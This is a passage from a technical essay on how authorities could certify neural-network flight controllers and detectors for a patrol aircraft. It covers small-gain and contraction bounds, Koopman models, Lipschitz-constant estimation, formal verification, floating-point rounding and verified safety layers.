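| 0.66 | 0.99 | 200 metres |
| 0.70 | 1.05 | No bound |

If engineers retrain the controller and the gain of the learned part rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the inequality becomes $-0.05\|e\|\le\|d\|$. This holds for any error, however large, so the theorem gives no bound.

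That doesn't prove instability, because a gain measures only size and ignores direction and timing. If every correction opposed the deviation immediately, the loop would follow $e=d-1.05e$, and a 2-metre disturbance would leave less than 1 metre of error. But a late correction can push the aircraft the way it is already going, and the theorem has to cover that case. An authority that refuses the retrained controller on these grounds does so for lack of evidence, and the manufacturer could come back with a finer analysis that takes timing into account.

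If the product of the Lipschitz constants is also 0.9, the right-hand side of the loop equation is a contraction, so by Banach's theorem each pattern of gusts has exactly one response. If the effects of two patterns under the steering law differ by at most 10 centimetres, the resulting tracks differ by at most a metre.

### Swapping one component

Real systems have many components, and their makers keep replacing them. Zhang (2026), in *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning*, proves how far the behaviour of a whole circuit can shift when somebody replaces one component. The theorem is about expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less. If the old and new components differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every admissible input, the values of the two circuits differ by at most

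$$\frac{L}{1-\kappa}\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $L$ is the factor by which the rest of the circuit can enlarge the difference in one pass, and $\kappa$ is the contraction factor of the closed loop. $L$ can be calculated with simple rules. A component that processes the altered output multiplies $L$ by its own Lipschitz constant, while an unchanged component that runs alongside does not affect $L$. An inner feedback loop multiplies $L$ by $1+\beta/(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the loop's own contraction factor and $\beta$ measures how strongly the signal inside the loop affects the output.

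The same arithmetic bounds deviations in metres. Suppose a filter smooths the position signal before the learned part of the controller receives it, and never enlarges differences. A new version of the filter gives outputs within 0.5 metres of the old one's. If the product of the Lipschitz constants is 0.9, both $L$ and $\kappa$ are 0.9, and the aircraft's track shifts by at most $0.9\times0.5/(1-0.9)=4.5$ metres.

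This is useful to a certifier. An authority could approve the new filter after examining only the filter, provided the containment claim has a margin of 4.5 metres. Suppliers could keep classified or proprietary designs secret from one another and share only the constants. For a retrained controller, $\varepsilon$ could also serve as the measure of change that Directive 3000.09 lacks.

The guarantee holds only if the replaced component appears once in the circuit, everything else stays the same, and the loop contracts with either version installed. If the filter also feeds the software that checks the boundary, it appears twice and needs a separate analysis. The bound $\varepsilon$ on the difference between the two versions must hold for all admissible inputs. A thousand comparison runs can't establish that, because they only show that $\varepsilon$ must be at least as large as the largest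 difference seen.

Worst-case bounds also multiply, so ten components in a row with Lipschitz constants of 1.2 have a combined bound of 6.2, even if no real signal could provoke the worst response from all ten. Zhang reports no experiments, but another bound in the paper gives a sense of how loose such results can be. It limits the error from evaluating a controller on a simplified model, such as a simulator. If each step's reward is at most 1 in size and each step counts for 1 percent less than the one before, the total cannot exceed 100. If the simulator's rewards are also exact and its next-state probabilities are off by at most 0.001, the bound on the error is 9.9, about a tenth of the largest possible total.

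### Koopman operators

A small-gain argument requires a gain for the aircraft as well as for the network. Engineers have standard methods for computing the gains of linear systems, but aircraft are nonlinear, which means that doubling a control movement doesn't exactly double the response.

The mathematician Bernard Koopman described a way around this in 1931. His method doesn't follow the state $x$ itself (position, speed, attitude and so on) but quantities measured from the state. If the state moves from $x$ to $f(x)$ in one step, the Koopman operator $\mathcal K$ turns a measured quantity $g$ into its value one step later:

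$$(\mathcal K g)(x)=g(f(x)).$$

This operator is linear even when $f$ isn't, because the next value of $g+h$ is always the next value of $g$ plus the next value of $h$.

Vaidya (2026), in *Data-to-Certificates (D2C)*, uses a small system that can illustrate the idea:

$$\dot y=a\,y,\qquad \dot z=y^2+b\,z,$$

where a dot marks a rate of change and $a$ and $b$ are constants.

The $y^2$ term makes the system nonlinear. But if we treat $s=y^2$ as a third measured quantity, then $\dot s=2a\,s$, and $y$, $z$ and $s$ satisfy linear equations exactly.

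Most systems are not this simple. In another of Vaidya's examples, $\dot x=-x+x^3$, predicting $x$ requires $x^3$, predicting $x^3$ requires $x^5$, and so on without end, so any finite list of these powers is incomplete. The system does have an exact linear coordinate, $x/\sqrt{1-x^2}$, but it works only for $x$ between $-1$ and $1$ and becomes infinite at the ends.

Vaidya proposes looking for inequalities where exact equations fail. For example, the function $e^{-x^2}$ never grows at a rate above one half, wherever $x$ starts. Because this bound permits growth, it doesn't show that the system settles down. To show that, a certifier would need a function that must shrink.

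### Finite lists and finite data

In practice, engineers choose a finite list of measured quantities, called a dictionary, and fit a matrix to recorded motion. *An overview of Koopman-based control* (2025) distinguishes two errors that result. Projection error comes from leaving quantities off the list. Learning error comes from fitting with limited data and from simplifying how control inputs enter the model. Recording more flights reduces the learning error but not the projection error.

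Bounds on these errors are recent. *Finite-data error bounds for Koopman-based prediction and control* (2021) contains what its authors believed was the first finite-data analysis for control systems. *Towards reliable data-based optimal and predictive control using extended DMD* (2022) bounded both errors using a dictionary that divides the state space into small cells. The amount of data required is of order $1/(\varepsilon^{2+2n}\delta)$ for an error $\varepsilon$, a failure probability $\delta$ and $n$ state variables. Halving the error therefore takes 64 times as much data with two state variables, and about 67 million times as much with the twelve in a full model of a quadcopter.

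The data requirement scales better under other assumptions. *Data-Driven optimal control via Koopman operators and Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equations* (2026) gives a requirement of order $1/(\eta^2\delta)$ for a relative error $\eta$, so halving the error takes four times as much data, regardless of the number of state variables.

Higuchi and Sato (2026), in *Contraction-Based Model Predictive Control using Bilinear Koopman Realizations with Proportional Error Bounds*, rely on a result that starts by assuming a bound on the projection error. A bound on the total one-step error $\xi$ follows:

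$$\|\xi(x,u)\|\le c_x\|\hat\Phi(x)\|+c_u\|u\|,$$

where $\hat\Phi(x)$ is the list of measured quantities and $u$ is the control input. The error vanishes as the system reaches its target, which lets the authors prove that the controlled system settles exactly there and not just nearby. The constants $c_x$ and $c_u$ each have a part that shrinks with more data and faster sampling, and a part that comes straight from the assumption.

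The bound holds with probability $1-\beta$ over the random draw of training data, not over individual flights. With $\beta$ at 5 percent, one data set in twenty could produce a wrong bound, which could then fail on flight after flight. A certifier who reads "95 percent" as "19 flights in 20" would therefore misunderstand the risk.

Another problem is that the error bound may not apply after the first predicted step. The bound covers only lists that come from real states, and the fitted matrix might predict $y=3$ and $y^2=8$, which no real state can satisfy. Higuchi and Sato therefore keep only the predicted state at each step and recompute the other quantities from it. They then prove that their controller stays within its limits at every sampling instant. The proof doesn't cover the time between samples, during which an aircraft flying at 50 metres per second and sampled ten times a second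 would travel 5 metres. They tested the controller in simulation, on a pendulum and on a robot avoiding obstacles.

### From the fitted model to the machine

A controller can be stable on the fitted model and still crash the machine. Abduweili and Liu (2026), in *Making Koopman Control Guarantees Hold on Robots*, trained 40 controllers by a standard Koopman method, ten for each of four simulated systems that fall over without control, such as a pole balanced on a cart. All 40 passed the usual test, which checks that errors die away in the fitted model, but were unstable on the simulated machines. In one case, the model predicted that the pole would recover from a tilt of 0.6 degrees, but it fell in the simulation.

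The usual test feeds the model its own predictions, but on the machine, physics determines the next state and the controller measures it at each step. Prediction accuracy didn't reveal which models would give unstable controllers either. On the simplest cart-and-pole system, two kinds of model had nearly the same error over 14 steps, 0.013 and 0.012, yet one kind gave unstable controllers and the other stable ones.

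Abuduweili and Liu prove that stability carries over from the model to the machine if the model matches the machine's response to small disturbances near the target closely enough, and they give a formula for how close the match must be. When they built this matching into the training, all 40 controllers were stable. One existing Koopman method stabilised 29 of the 40 cases without the new technique, so the failures are not evidence against Koopman methods in general.

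Their paper also includes a test that uses only recorded data, but it is overly conservative. With measurement noise of just $10^{-6}$ on the pair of linked poles, the test couldn't confirm the stability of any of 20 stable controllers. It also needs a bound on the curvature of the dynamics, and the estimated bound was too low in 20 of 100 trials on the simpler system. The paper therefore calls its results empirical checks, not formal certificates.

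Conformal prediction statistically bounds the difference between the model's predictions and the machine's real motion. Engineers record the prediction errors and take a high percentile $q$. A new error stays below $q$ with a stated probability if it is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that the order of the errors carries no information. *Conformal Koopman for Embedded Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (Hirano and Tsukamoto, 2026) combines this bound with contraction. The tracking error, measured in the model's own coordinates, settles within a radius proportional to $q/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the rate at which errors shrink in the controlled linear model. This is the formula from the patrol aircraft's loop, with a statistical estimate in place of the disturbance.

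This is also the only one of these 2026 papers with a test on a real robot, a drone with flapping wings. The Koopman controller didn't move the wings directly but sent target positions to a conventional onboard controller. The paper reports accurate tracking, but a test on one small drone with a conventional controller underneath is modest evidence of how the method would perform on a border patrol.

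The statistics can require a lot of data. To cover a whole flight, Hirano and Tsukamoto divide the allowed failure probability by the number of steps. A ten-minute flight with ten steps a second has 6,000 steps. Allowing a 5 percent chance of failure over the flight leaves a chance of one in 120,000 at each step, so the method needs about 120,000 recorded errors before it can give any finite bound.

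In *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2026) need far fewer samples because they treat each flight as one sample and score it by its worst error. They compute the region the fitted model could reach at each step, then enlarge it to allow for the model's errors. For a simulated quadcopter with twelve state variables, 100 calibration flights were enough for a 99 percent guarantee over 200 steps, and every test flight stayed inside the predicted region. The calculation took 0.7 seconds, compared with 2,153 seconds for a method that bounds the nonlinear motion directly. The slower method covers every case within its assumptions, while the faster one allows one flight in a hundred to leave the region.

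A failure rate of one in a hundred is far too high near an airline route. Reducing it to one in a million by the same method would take about a million calibration flights. Those flights would also have to resemble the mission, and an enemy with a jammer can make the mission different.

### What the certifier needs to see

The first thing to check is which norm the guarantee uses. Many small-gain results use an energy norm, $\sqrt{\int |e(t)|^2\,dt}$, which adds up deviation over time. An aircraft that is 8 metres off track for 100 seconds has the same energy norm as one that is 40 metres off for 4 seconds. If the boundary is 30 metres away, only the second aircraft crosses it. The containment claim therefore needs a bound in the peak norm.

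The region matters because gains change with the conditions. Control surfaces produce force roughly in proportion to the square of airspeed, so flying 10 percent faster makes them about 21 percent stronger. If the aircraft's gain of 1.5 rose by the same proportion, the product would be 1.09 and the argument would no longer give a bound. The error bound must also fit inside the region where the gains are valid. Suppose engineers established the gains of 0.6 and 1.5 only for deviations up to 100 metres. A 12-metre disturbance would give a bound of 120 metres, which is outside that range, so the argument would fail even though the product is still 0.9.

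The size of the disturbance is the most doubtful assumption. The 2 metres in the example cover only gusts, but the containment claim also allows position errors of up to 20 metres, and the learned part of the controller would react to those as if the aircraft had really moved. This reaction could add as much as $0.9\times20=18$ metres to the disturbance, which would raise the bound from 20 metres to 200, before counting the steering law's own reaction. A bound of 200 metres lies outside the region where the gains hold, so the small-gain argument doesn't yet support the containment claim as written. The engineers would need a better position signal or a lower gain.

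Finally, the certifier needs to see the margin, because the gains themselves are uncertain. The 0.6 is hard to compute for a trained network, and the 1.5 comes from a model of the aircraft. If the aircraft's true gain is 5 percent higher, the bound rises from 20 metres to 36. If it is 12 percent higher, there is no bound. Suppose the authority sets a limit of 50 metres and the manufacturer submits a retrained controller whose learned part has a gain of 0.62. The controller passes if the aircraft's gain is exactly 1.5, which gives a bound of 29 metres, but fails if that gain is 5 percent higher, which gives a bound of 85 metres.

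## Can such guarantees be computed for a trained neural network?

Engineers can compute useful guarantees for small neural networks, but for large ones, the bounds that are feasible to compute are usually too loose to certify anything. The patrol aircraft has one of each. Its flight controller takes about a dozen numbers as input and might need only a few hundred neurons, while its detector takes whole images and has millions of weights.

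The containment argument relied on an assumed gain of 0.6 degrees per metre for the learned part of the controller. Engineers have to derive that figure from the network's weights, because test runs can't establish an upper limit. They usually do this by bounding the Lipschitz constant, which also bounds the gain if the network outputs zero for zero input. The bound has to be tight, because the small-gain argument fails if the figure reaches two-thirds of a degree per metre.

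### Multiplying the layers' norms

The simplest method bounds each layer separately and multiplies the results. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W$, adds constants, and applies an activation function to each number. The most common one is ReLU, which turns $u$ into $\max(0,u)$. The constants cancel when we compare two inputs, and ReLU never enlarges a difference. That leaves the matrix, whose Lipschitz constant is its spectral norm $\|W\|$, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For a network with $K$ layers,

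$$L(f)\le \|W_K\|\cdots\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|.$$

A computer can evaluate this quickly even for a very large network, but the answer can be far too high. Take two layers with a ReLU between them:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each matrix can double a vector's length, so the product bound is 4. But the first layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the second layer reverses this. The whole network therefore computes $(\max(0,x_1),\max(0,x_2))$, and its true constant is 1. Ten of these blocks in a row still have a constant of 1, because ReLU leaves non-negative numbers unchanged, but their product bound is $4^{10}$, or about a million.

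The product would be exact only if the direction that each layer stretches most were also the direction that the next layer stretches most, which is rare in trained networks. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, trained networks with only two inputs so that they could closely estimate the true constant by searching a fine grid of inputs. For a network with four layers, the product was 33 and the search found 6.6. For one with ten layers, the product was 19,248 and the search found about 17. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, the product was 36 million. Its true constant is unknown, but Scaman and Virmaux thought it was probably well below that.

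Their own method, SeqLip, takes account of how neighbouring layers line up. It lowered the figure to 2,463 for the ten-layer network and to about 5.5 million for AlexNet. For large networks, however, it relies on a search that can miss the worst case. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the result may then fall below the true constant. A certifier therefore can't use such a figure as a guarantee.

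### What a loose bound does to a classifier

A Lipschitz bound on a classifier gives a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the input can alter the answer. Suppose the detector gives each patch of an image one score for "vehicle" and another for "no vehicle", and that the winning score leads by a margin $m$. If the patch changes by a Euclidean distance of at most $r$, the pair of scores moves by at most $Lr$. The cheapest way to close the gap is to lower one score by $m/2$ and raise the other by $m/2$, which takes a move of $m/\sqrt2$. The answer therefore can't change within

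$$r=\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

If each pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 1, the margin is 3 and the constant is 1, then the radius is 2.12. An enemy could turn any four pixels from black to white, or shift every pixel in a 100-by-100 patch by five of the camera's 255 brightness steps, without changing the detector's answer.

With the product bound for ten blocks, the radius shrinks to 0.000002. The smallest change the camera can record in one pixel is 1/255, or about 0.004, so the certificate is correct but covers no image other than the original.

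A small Lipschitz constant doesn't by itself guarantee a large radius. Dividing all the detector's scores by 1,000 would divide its Lipschitz constant by 1,000, but it would also shrink the margin by the same factor, leaving the radius unchanged. Engineers can't rescale the controller's output this way, because the output is a physical movement and a thousandth of that movement would not steer the aircraft.

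Even a radius of 2.12 covers little of what smugglers would do. It protects against faint noise and subtle tampering with an image, but a camouflage net changes thousands of pixels and can exceed the radius. So can a lorry moving slightly to the left, although any person would still see a lorry.

### Why the exact constant is out of reach

A ReLU neuron is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off, outputting zero. For any one pattern of on and off neurons, the network is linear and its largest stretch is easy to compute. But $n$ neurons allow up to $2^n$ patterns, which is about $10^{15}$ for 50 neurons.

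Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, even for a network with only two layers of weights. A fast algorithm that works for every such network is therefore unlikely, because it would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Their proof takes one problem from that family, maximising a quadratic expression over a cube, and constructs a network whose Lipschitz constant gives the answer.

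The result concerns exact answers and worst cases, but an authority needs only an upper bound that is tight enough for the one network the manufacturer has submitted.

### Tighter bounds

Combettes and Pesquet (2019), in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*, start from the fact that ReLU is half a linear function:

$$\max(0,u)=\tfrac12u+\tfrac12|u|.$$

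Operators of this kind, part identity and part something that never enlarges differences, are called averaged. Along the identity half, the two matrices on either side of the ReLU simply multiply each other, so opposite stretches can cancel. Only the other half needs the pessimistic product. For two layers this gives

$$L\le\tfrac12\big(\|W_2W_1\|+\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|\big).$$

In the worked example $W_2W_1$ is the identity matrix, with norm 1, so the bound is $(1+4)/2=2.5$ instead of 4. On 1,000 random networks with three layers, their bound averaged 67 percent of the product. A finer version, which takes the worst on/off pattern, averaged 45 percent. They also proved that if no weight is negative, the norm of the multiplied matrices is a valid bound. That gives 1 for the example, but ordinary training produces weights of both signs. The number of terms in the general formula doubles with each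 extra layer, so the formula is impractical for deep networks.

Fazlyab and colleagues developed LipSDP, which replaces each ReLU with an inequality. If a neuron's input changes by $\Delta u$, its output changes by some $\Delta v$ between zero and $\Delta u$. Therefore

$$\Delta v\,(\Delta u-\Delta v)\ge 0.$$

The computer then looks for the smallest number $\rho$, and a non-negative multiplier $\lambda_i$ for each neuron, such that every possible change satisfies

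$$\rho\,\|\Delta x\|^2-\|\Delta y\|^2\;\ge\;2\sum_i\lambda_i\,\Delta v_i(\Delta u_i-\Delta v_i).$$

The right-hand side can't be negative, so the output change $\|\Delta y\|$ is at most $\sqrt\rho$ times the input change $\|\Delta x\|$. This search is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves to its global minimum.

The answer for the worked example can be checked by hand. With multipliers of 1/4 and 4 and $\rho=1$, the left side minus the right side equals

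$$(\Delta x_1-\tfrac12\Delta v_1)^2+(\Delta x_2-2\Delta v_2)^2.$$

A sum of squares is never negative, so the bound is 1, which is the true constant. A version of LipSDP that needs less computation uses one multiplier for a whole layer and gives a bound of 2.125. In the table, the bound for ten blocks is the bound for one block raised to the tenth power, and the margin is 3, as in the detector example.

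| Method | One block | Ten blocks | Certified radius for ten blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 4 | 1,048,576 | 0.000002 |
| Averaged operators | 2.5 | 9,537 | 0.0002 |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per layer | 2.125 | 1,878 | 0.001 |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per neuron | 1 | 1 | 2.12 |
| True constant | 1 | 1 | 2.12 |

Three of the four methods give a radius smaller than one brightness step in one pixel, even though two of those three improve greatly on the product.

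The original paper also proposes a third version of LipSDP, which adds inequalities linking pairs of neurons and which it presents as the most accurate. An authority should reject any certificate that uses it, because the added inequality is false. It states that

$$(\Delta v_1-\Delta v_2)\big[(\Delta u_1-\Delta u_2)-(\Delta v_1-\Delta v_2)\big]\ge0.$$

Suppose the inputs of two neurons both rise by 1, but only the first neuron is on. Then $\Delta u_1=\Delta u_2=1$, $\Delta v_1=1$ and $\Delta v_2=0$, and the left side is $-1$. The network $\max(0,x)-\max(0,x-5)$ rises from 0 to 5 as $x$ does, so its constant is 1, but this version of LipSDP would certify a constant arbitrarily close to zero. The two versions in the table don't use the false inequality and remain sound. A certifier who checked only that the software had run correctly would miss the error, so someone also has to check the mathematics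 behind the tool.

LipSDP is slow on large networks. With one multiplier per neuron, Fazlyab and colleagues needed 5 seconds to bound a network with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons and 735 seconds for one with 3,000. They bounded a 500-layer network with 50,000 neurons in about 12 minutes by splitting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying the bounds, which brings back some of the looseness. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, found a way to split the large matrix condition into smaller ones without losing accuracy. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), these methods still scale much less well than the simple product. They can handle a controller with a few hundred neurons but not a modern detector.

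The choice of norm can also weaken the guarantee. LipSDP measures input changes by Euclidean distance. If the authority instead assumes that all 12 of the controller's inputs can be wrong at once, each by up to a stated amount, the bound grows by a factor of $\sqrt{12}$, or about 3.5.

Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty by training the network to have a small constant. They keep the norm of every matrix below a chosen limit during training, so that even the crude product of the norms is a useful bound. If the learned part of the patrol aircraft's controller has three layers, each with a norm of at most 0.84, the product is at most 0.593, and engineers don't need to solve a semidefinite program.

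The drawback is a less flexible network. When Fazlyab and colleagues trained classifiers more strongly for robustness, both the Lipschitz constant and the accuracy fell. The aircraft can probably tolerate this because the simple steering law provides most of the control and the learned part only refines it, whereas a detector has no such law to rely on.

### Checking one region at a time

A Lipschitz constant describes the whole network with one number, but a certifier often needs to check something narrower, such as whether the controller always commands a turn away from the boundary when the aircraft is within 100 metres of it and heading towards it. These conditions define a region of inputs, and the verifier has to prove that no input in that region gives the wrong command.

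Constraint solvers look for a counterexample. They treat each ReLU as a choice between two sets of linear equations, one for on and one for off, and add the condition that the command is wrong. If an exhaustive search finds no input that satisfies both the equations and this condition, the property holds for the whole region. Any input the search does find is a specific failure the engineers can study.

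The collision-avoidance networks of ACAS Xu, an experimental system for unmanned aircraft, are a common test case for verification tools. Each network has 300 hidden neurons, which allows about $2\times10^{90}$ on/off patterns. No solver can check these one by one, so it has to rule out large groups at once. For instance, proving that a neuron stays on throughout the input region eliminates half of the patterns.

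Bound propagation is faster and less exact. It starts from the range of each input and computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer. Take a tiny network that returns the size of a deviation $x$ between $-1$ and 1:

$$y=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x).$$

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so simple interval arithmetic gives a range of 0 to 2 for $y$. The true maximum is 1, because the two terms can't both be large at once. This calculation can't prove a requirement that $y$ stay below 1.5.

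The verifier can tighten this bound in two ways. It can split the region at $x=0$, so that one term is zero in each half and the bound drops to 1. It can also carry straight-line bounds in $x$ through the network instead of plain numbers. Over this range, $\max(0,x)$ never exceeds $(1+x)/2$ and $\max(0,-x)$ never exceeds $(1-x)/2$. Adding these cancels $x$ and again gives a bound of 1.

Engineers may replace complicated equations of motion with a neural network that approximates them, and then need proof that the two never differ by more than some $\varepsilon$. Such a proof matters for the aircraft's gain of 1.5. Earlier work gave the full nonlinear problem to general-purpose solvers, which needed so much computation that it severely limited the size of the networks. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) combines solving and splitting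 instead.

The newer method divides the region into boxes. In each box, it replaces the equations with a straight-line approximation with a proven error limit. A solver called Marabou then searches for an input at which the network deviates too much. Whenever it finds one, the software compares the network with the true equations at that point. If the alarm is false, the software splits the box and tries again.

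If every box passes, engineers can treat $\varepsilon$ as one more bounded disturbance, like a gust. The method handled systems with up to seven dimensions, whereas a full quadcopter model has twelve. It also requires the equations, or at least proven limits on them, and flight recordings alone can't provide either.

### Language models

Military staff also use language models, and these raise a more basic difficulty. Most of them are transformers, whose attention layers replace each input with a weighted average of all the inputs. In the simplest case the inputs are single numbers $x_1,\dots,x_N$, and the layer computes

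$$y_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{x_ix_j}}{\sum_k e^{x_ix_k}}.$$

This is called dot-product attention because, when the inputs are vectors, the exponent contains their dot product. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that such a layer has no global Lipschitz constant in any of the usual norms.

An example with three inputs, 0, $t$ and $-t$, shows why. The first output is 0 because all three weights are equal. If the first input moves slightly away from zero, the weights shift towards $t$ or $-t$ at a rate proportional to $t$. The values being averaged are also proportional to $t$, so the two effects multiply, and the slope of the first output is $(1+2t^2)/3$. This slope is 67 when $t$ is 10 and 6,667 when $t$ is 100, and it has no upper limit.

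*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this is not a significant limitation in practice, because a model has finitely many possible inputs and they are therefore bounded. That is a fair reply to the claim that no constant exists, but the constant could still be too large to be useful. Another option is to change the design. *On the Regularity of Attention* (2021) describes a form of attention whose weights depend on the distance between inputs and whose bound stays the same however large the inputs become.

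*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) provides the best evidence on how keeping the Lipschitz constant small throughout training affects accuracy. A small model with a bound below 2 reached 60 percent accuracy on text by Shakespeare. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21 percent on text from the internet, compared with 39.4 percent for an ordinary model of the same kind. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy required a bound of $10^{264}$.

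That figure is an upper bound, and the model's real sensitivity may be vastly smaller. But a certifier can rely only on a proven bound, and with a margin of 3 this one gives a certified radius of about $2\times10^{-264}$. The models were tiny by current standards, so the experiment doesn't show whether a large model could combine a small bound with good accuracy.

Even a tight bound on a language model would matter to few commanders, because it limits only how much the output changes when the numbers that represent a text change slightly. Inserting "not" into an order changes those numbers a good deal, and the output should change too. For the patrol mission, a Lipschitz bound is therefore much more useful for the controller than for a language model that summarises the detector's reports.

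### What happens as the region grows

The operating domain in the containment claim covers winds of up to 15 metres per second, so a proof that holds only in light winds is not enough. Extending a proof to a larger region can be hard even for very small systems. Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, tested this on a standard model of two connected electrical generators with only two state variables, the angle between the machines and the speed at which that angle changes.

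The aim was to prove contraction, which can depend on how one measures distance. A contraction metric is a rule for measuring distance, which may vary from place to place, under which nearby motions always draw together. If $M(x)$ is the matrix that defines distance at state $x$, and $A(x)$ describes how small deviations evolve there, the requirement is

$$\dot M+A^{\mathsf T}M+MA+2\lambda M\preceq0.$$

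Here $\dot M$ is the rate at which $M$ changes along the motion, $\lambda$ is the required rate of contraction, and $\preceq0$ means that the matrix on the left has no positive eigenvalue. A small network with 39 parameters generated a candidate for $M$. A separate verifier tried to prove the inequality everywhere in a square region by dividing the region into as many as 8,191 boxes.

Preciado repeated this from 20 random starting points for each of three regions:

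| Half-width of the region | Proofs out of 20, up to 8,191 boxes | Proofs out of 20, up to 65,535 boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the width of the region took the success rate from 100 percent to zero. The last column shows that this was partly due to too little computation. Two of the metrics for the middle region were valid, but the verifier ran out of boxes before it could prove it. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that no metric exists. The largest region may also be harder for a physical reason, because it includes angles at which the force that pulls the machines back together weakens as they move apart.

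The success in the smallest region also does little to support using neural networks, because Preciado found a fixed matrix with four simple entries that satisfies the inequality there too. Manufacturers should try such a matrix first, since an inspector can check it by hand.

More dimensions make the problem worse. An inequality can be proved over a region by checking it at the points of a fine grid, with enough margin to cover the gaps between them. From measurements on another system with two variables, Preciado estimates that this needs about 250,000 points in two dimensions, $2.4\times10^{11}$ in four and $4.1\times10^{17}$ in six. The same formula gives about $10^{37}$ points in twelve dimensions. These estimates assume that the margin stays equally good in higher dimensions, which nobody has tested.

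Verifiers that split boxes only where necessary perform much better in easy cases. One used 121 boxes and took a tenth of a second on a metric that took the grid method three seconds. In three dimensions, however, the box method proved only 11 of 20 cases, and in the worst case the computation it requires also grows exponentially.

The generators can leave the square even if the inequality holds throughout it, and the certificate then no longer applies. Preciado therefore used an energy argument to find a smaller area that the system never leaves once inside. The patrol aircraft would need a similar argument for its speed and attitude, as well as the one showing that it stays within its patrol area.

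### When the proof and the program use different numbers

All the proofs so far concern real numbers, which have unlimited precision, but the aircraft's computer rounds its numbers. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, numbers just above 16,777,216 are spaced 2 apart, so the computer can't store 16,777,217 and rounds it down to 16,777,216.

Rounding can make a proven property false. Suppose the last stage of the controller adds 16,777,216 to its command, applies a ReLU, and subtracts 16,777,216. In exact arithmetic, the stage leaves any reasonable command unchanged and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. On the aircraft's computer, a command of 1.00 degree comes out as 0 and a command of 1.01 degrees comes out as 2. A change of 0.01 degrees in the input therefore changes the output by 2 degrees, 200 times the proven limit.

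Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a stage, but a saboteur at a supplier could insert one. A verifier that assumes real-number arithmetic would approve the network, and the fault would appear only in flight.

The loop equation shows how much damage this does. If rounding can shift the learned part's output by up to $\varepsilon$ degrees, the largest deviation satisfies

$$\|e\|\le 2+1.5\,(0.6\,\|e\|+\varepsilon),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \|e\|\le 20+15\,\varepsilon\ \text{metres}.$$

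If an analysis shows that rounding never changes the output by more than 0.001 degrees, rounding adds at most 1.5 centimetres to the bound, a negligible amount. The sabotaged stage can shift a command by a full degree, which raises the bound from 20 metres to 35, so the aircraft can cross a boundary 30 metres away.

One remedy is to make the verifier account for its own rounding. Preciado's software treats the stored weights as exact and rounds every upper bound up and every lower bound down, so rounding can make a proof fail but can't make the software accept a false one. The proof applies to the network as a mathematical function and doesn't cover rounding in a separate program that runs the network on an aircraft.

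To cover that program, the verifier has to widen its ranges at every step by the largest rounding error the aircraft's processor can make. It must also allow for different orders of addition, because fast processors often rearrange long sums and this can change the result. In the 32-bit format, 16,777,216 plus 1 minus 16,777,216 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, but 1 if it subtracts first. This is one reason the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines. Engineers can remove the dependence on order by converting the controller to whole-number arithmetic, in which the order of addition doesn't matter as long as no sum exceeds the largest number the format can hold. They then have to verify the converted network, because the conversion changes the weights.

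An authority could also limit the size of any weight or constant, which would have exposed the sabotaged stage immediately. The certificate should specify the number format, compiler and processor as part of the system version. If the air force moves the controller to a new processor, someone has to repeat the rounding analysis, even though the weights are unchanged.

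## Can a verified safety layer around the model carry the guarantee instead?

Engineers can put a small, verified program between the learned controller and the control surfaces, and have it take over before the aircraft crosses the boundary. The program can guarantee that the aircraft stays inside without any proof about the network, as long as the position signal is sound. This approach helps much less with the detector, because no simple program can check whether the detector has recognised a vehicle correctly.

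### Trusting the simpler parts

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, start from aviation's limit on catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems, which is about one in a billion flying hours. If a system has run for $n$ hours without failing and assessors know nothing else about it, the chance it will run for another $n$ hours is only about even. Testing alone would therefore take around a billion hours, or 115,000 years, to support that rate. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century.

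Regulators approve airliners anyway because engineers understand how their systems work. If assessors are 95 percent confident that a design contains no faults, $n$ hours of testing without a failure support a prediction of about $10n$ more failure-free hours. Regulators can also begin with a small fleet. If the fleet flies 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing are enough to support that prediction for the year, and the year's experience then helps to justify the next.

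Bloomfield and Rushby think that nobody can currently understand a learned model well enough to justify this tenfold credit. They would place as little trust in the model as possible and surround it with simpler components that engineers can design and check by conventional methods. They accept that the alternative, trying to make the model itself trustworthy through training and examination, also has merit. Their pessimism is more warranted for the detector than for the flight controller, because a verifier can prove a good deal about a network of a few hundred neurons.

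### Monitor, switch and backup

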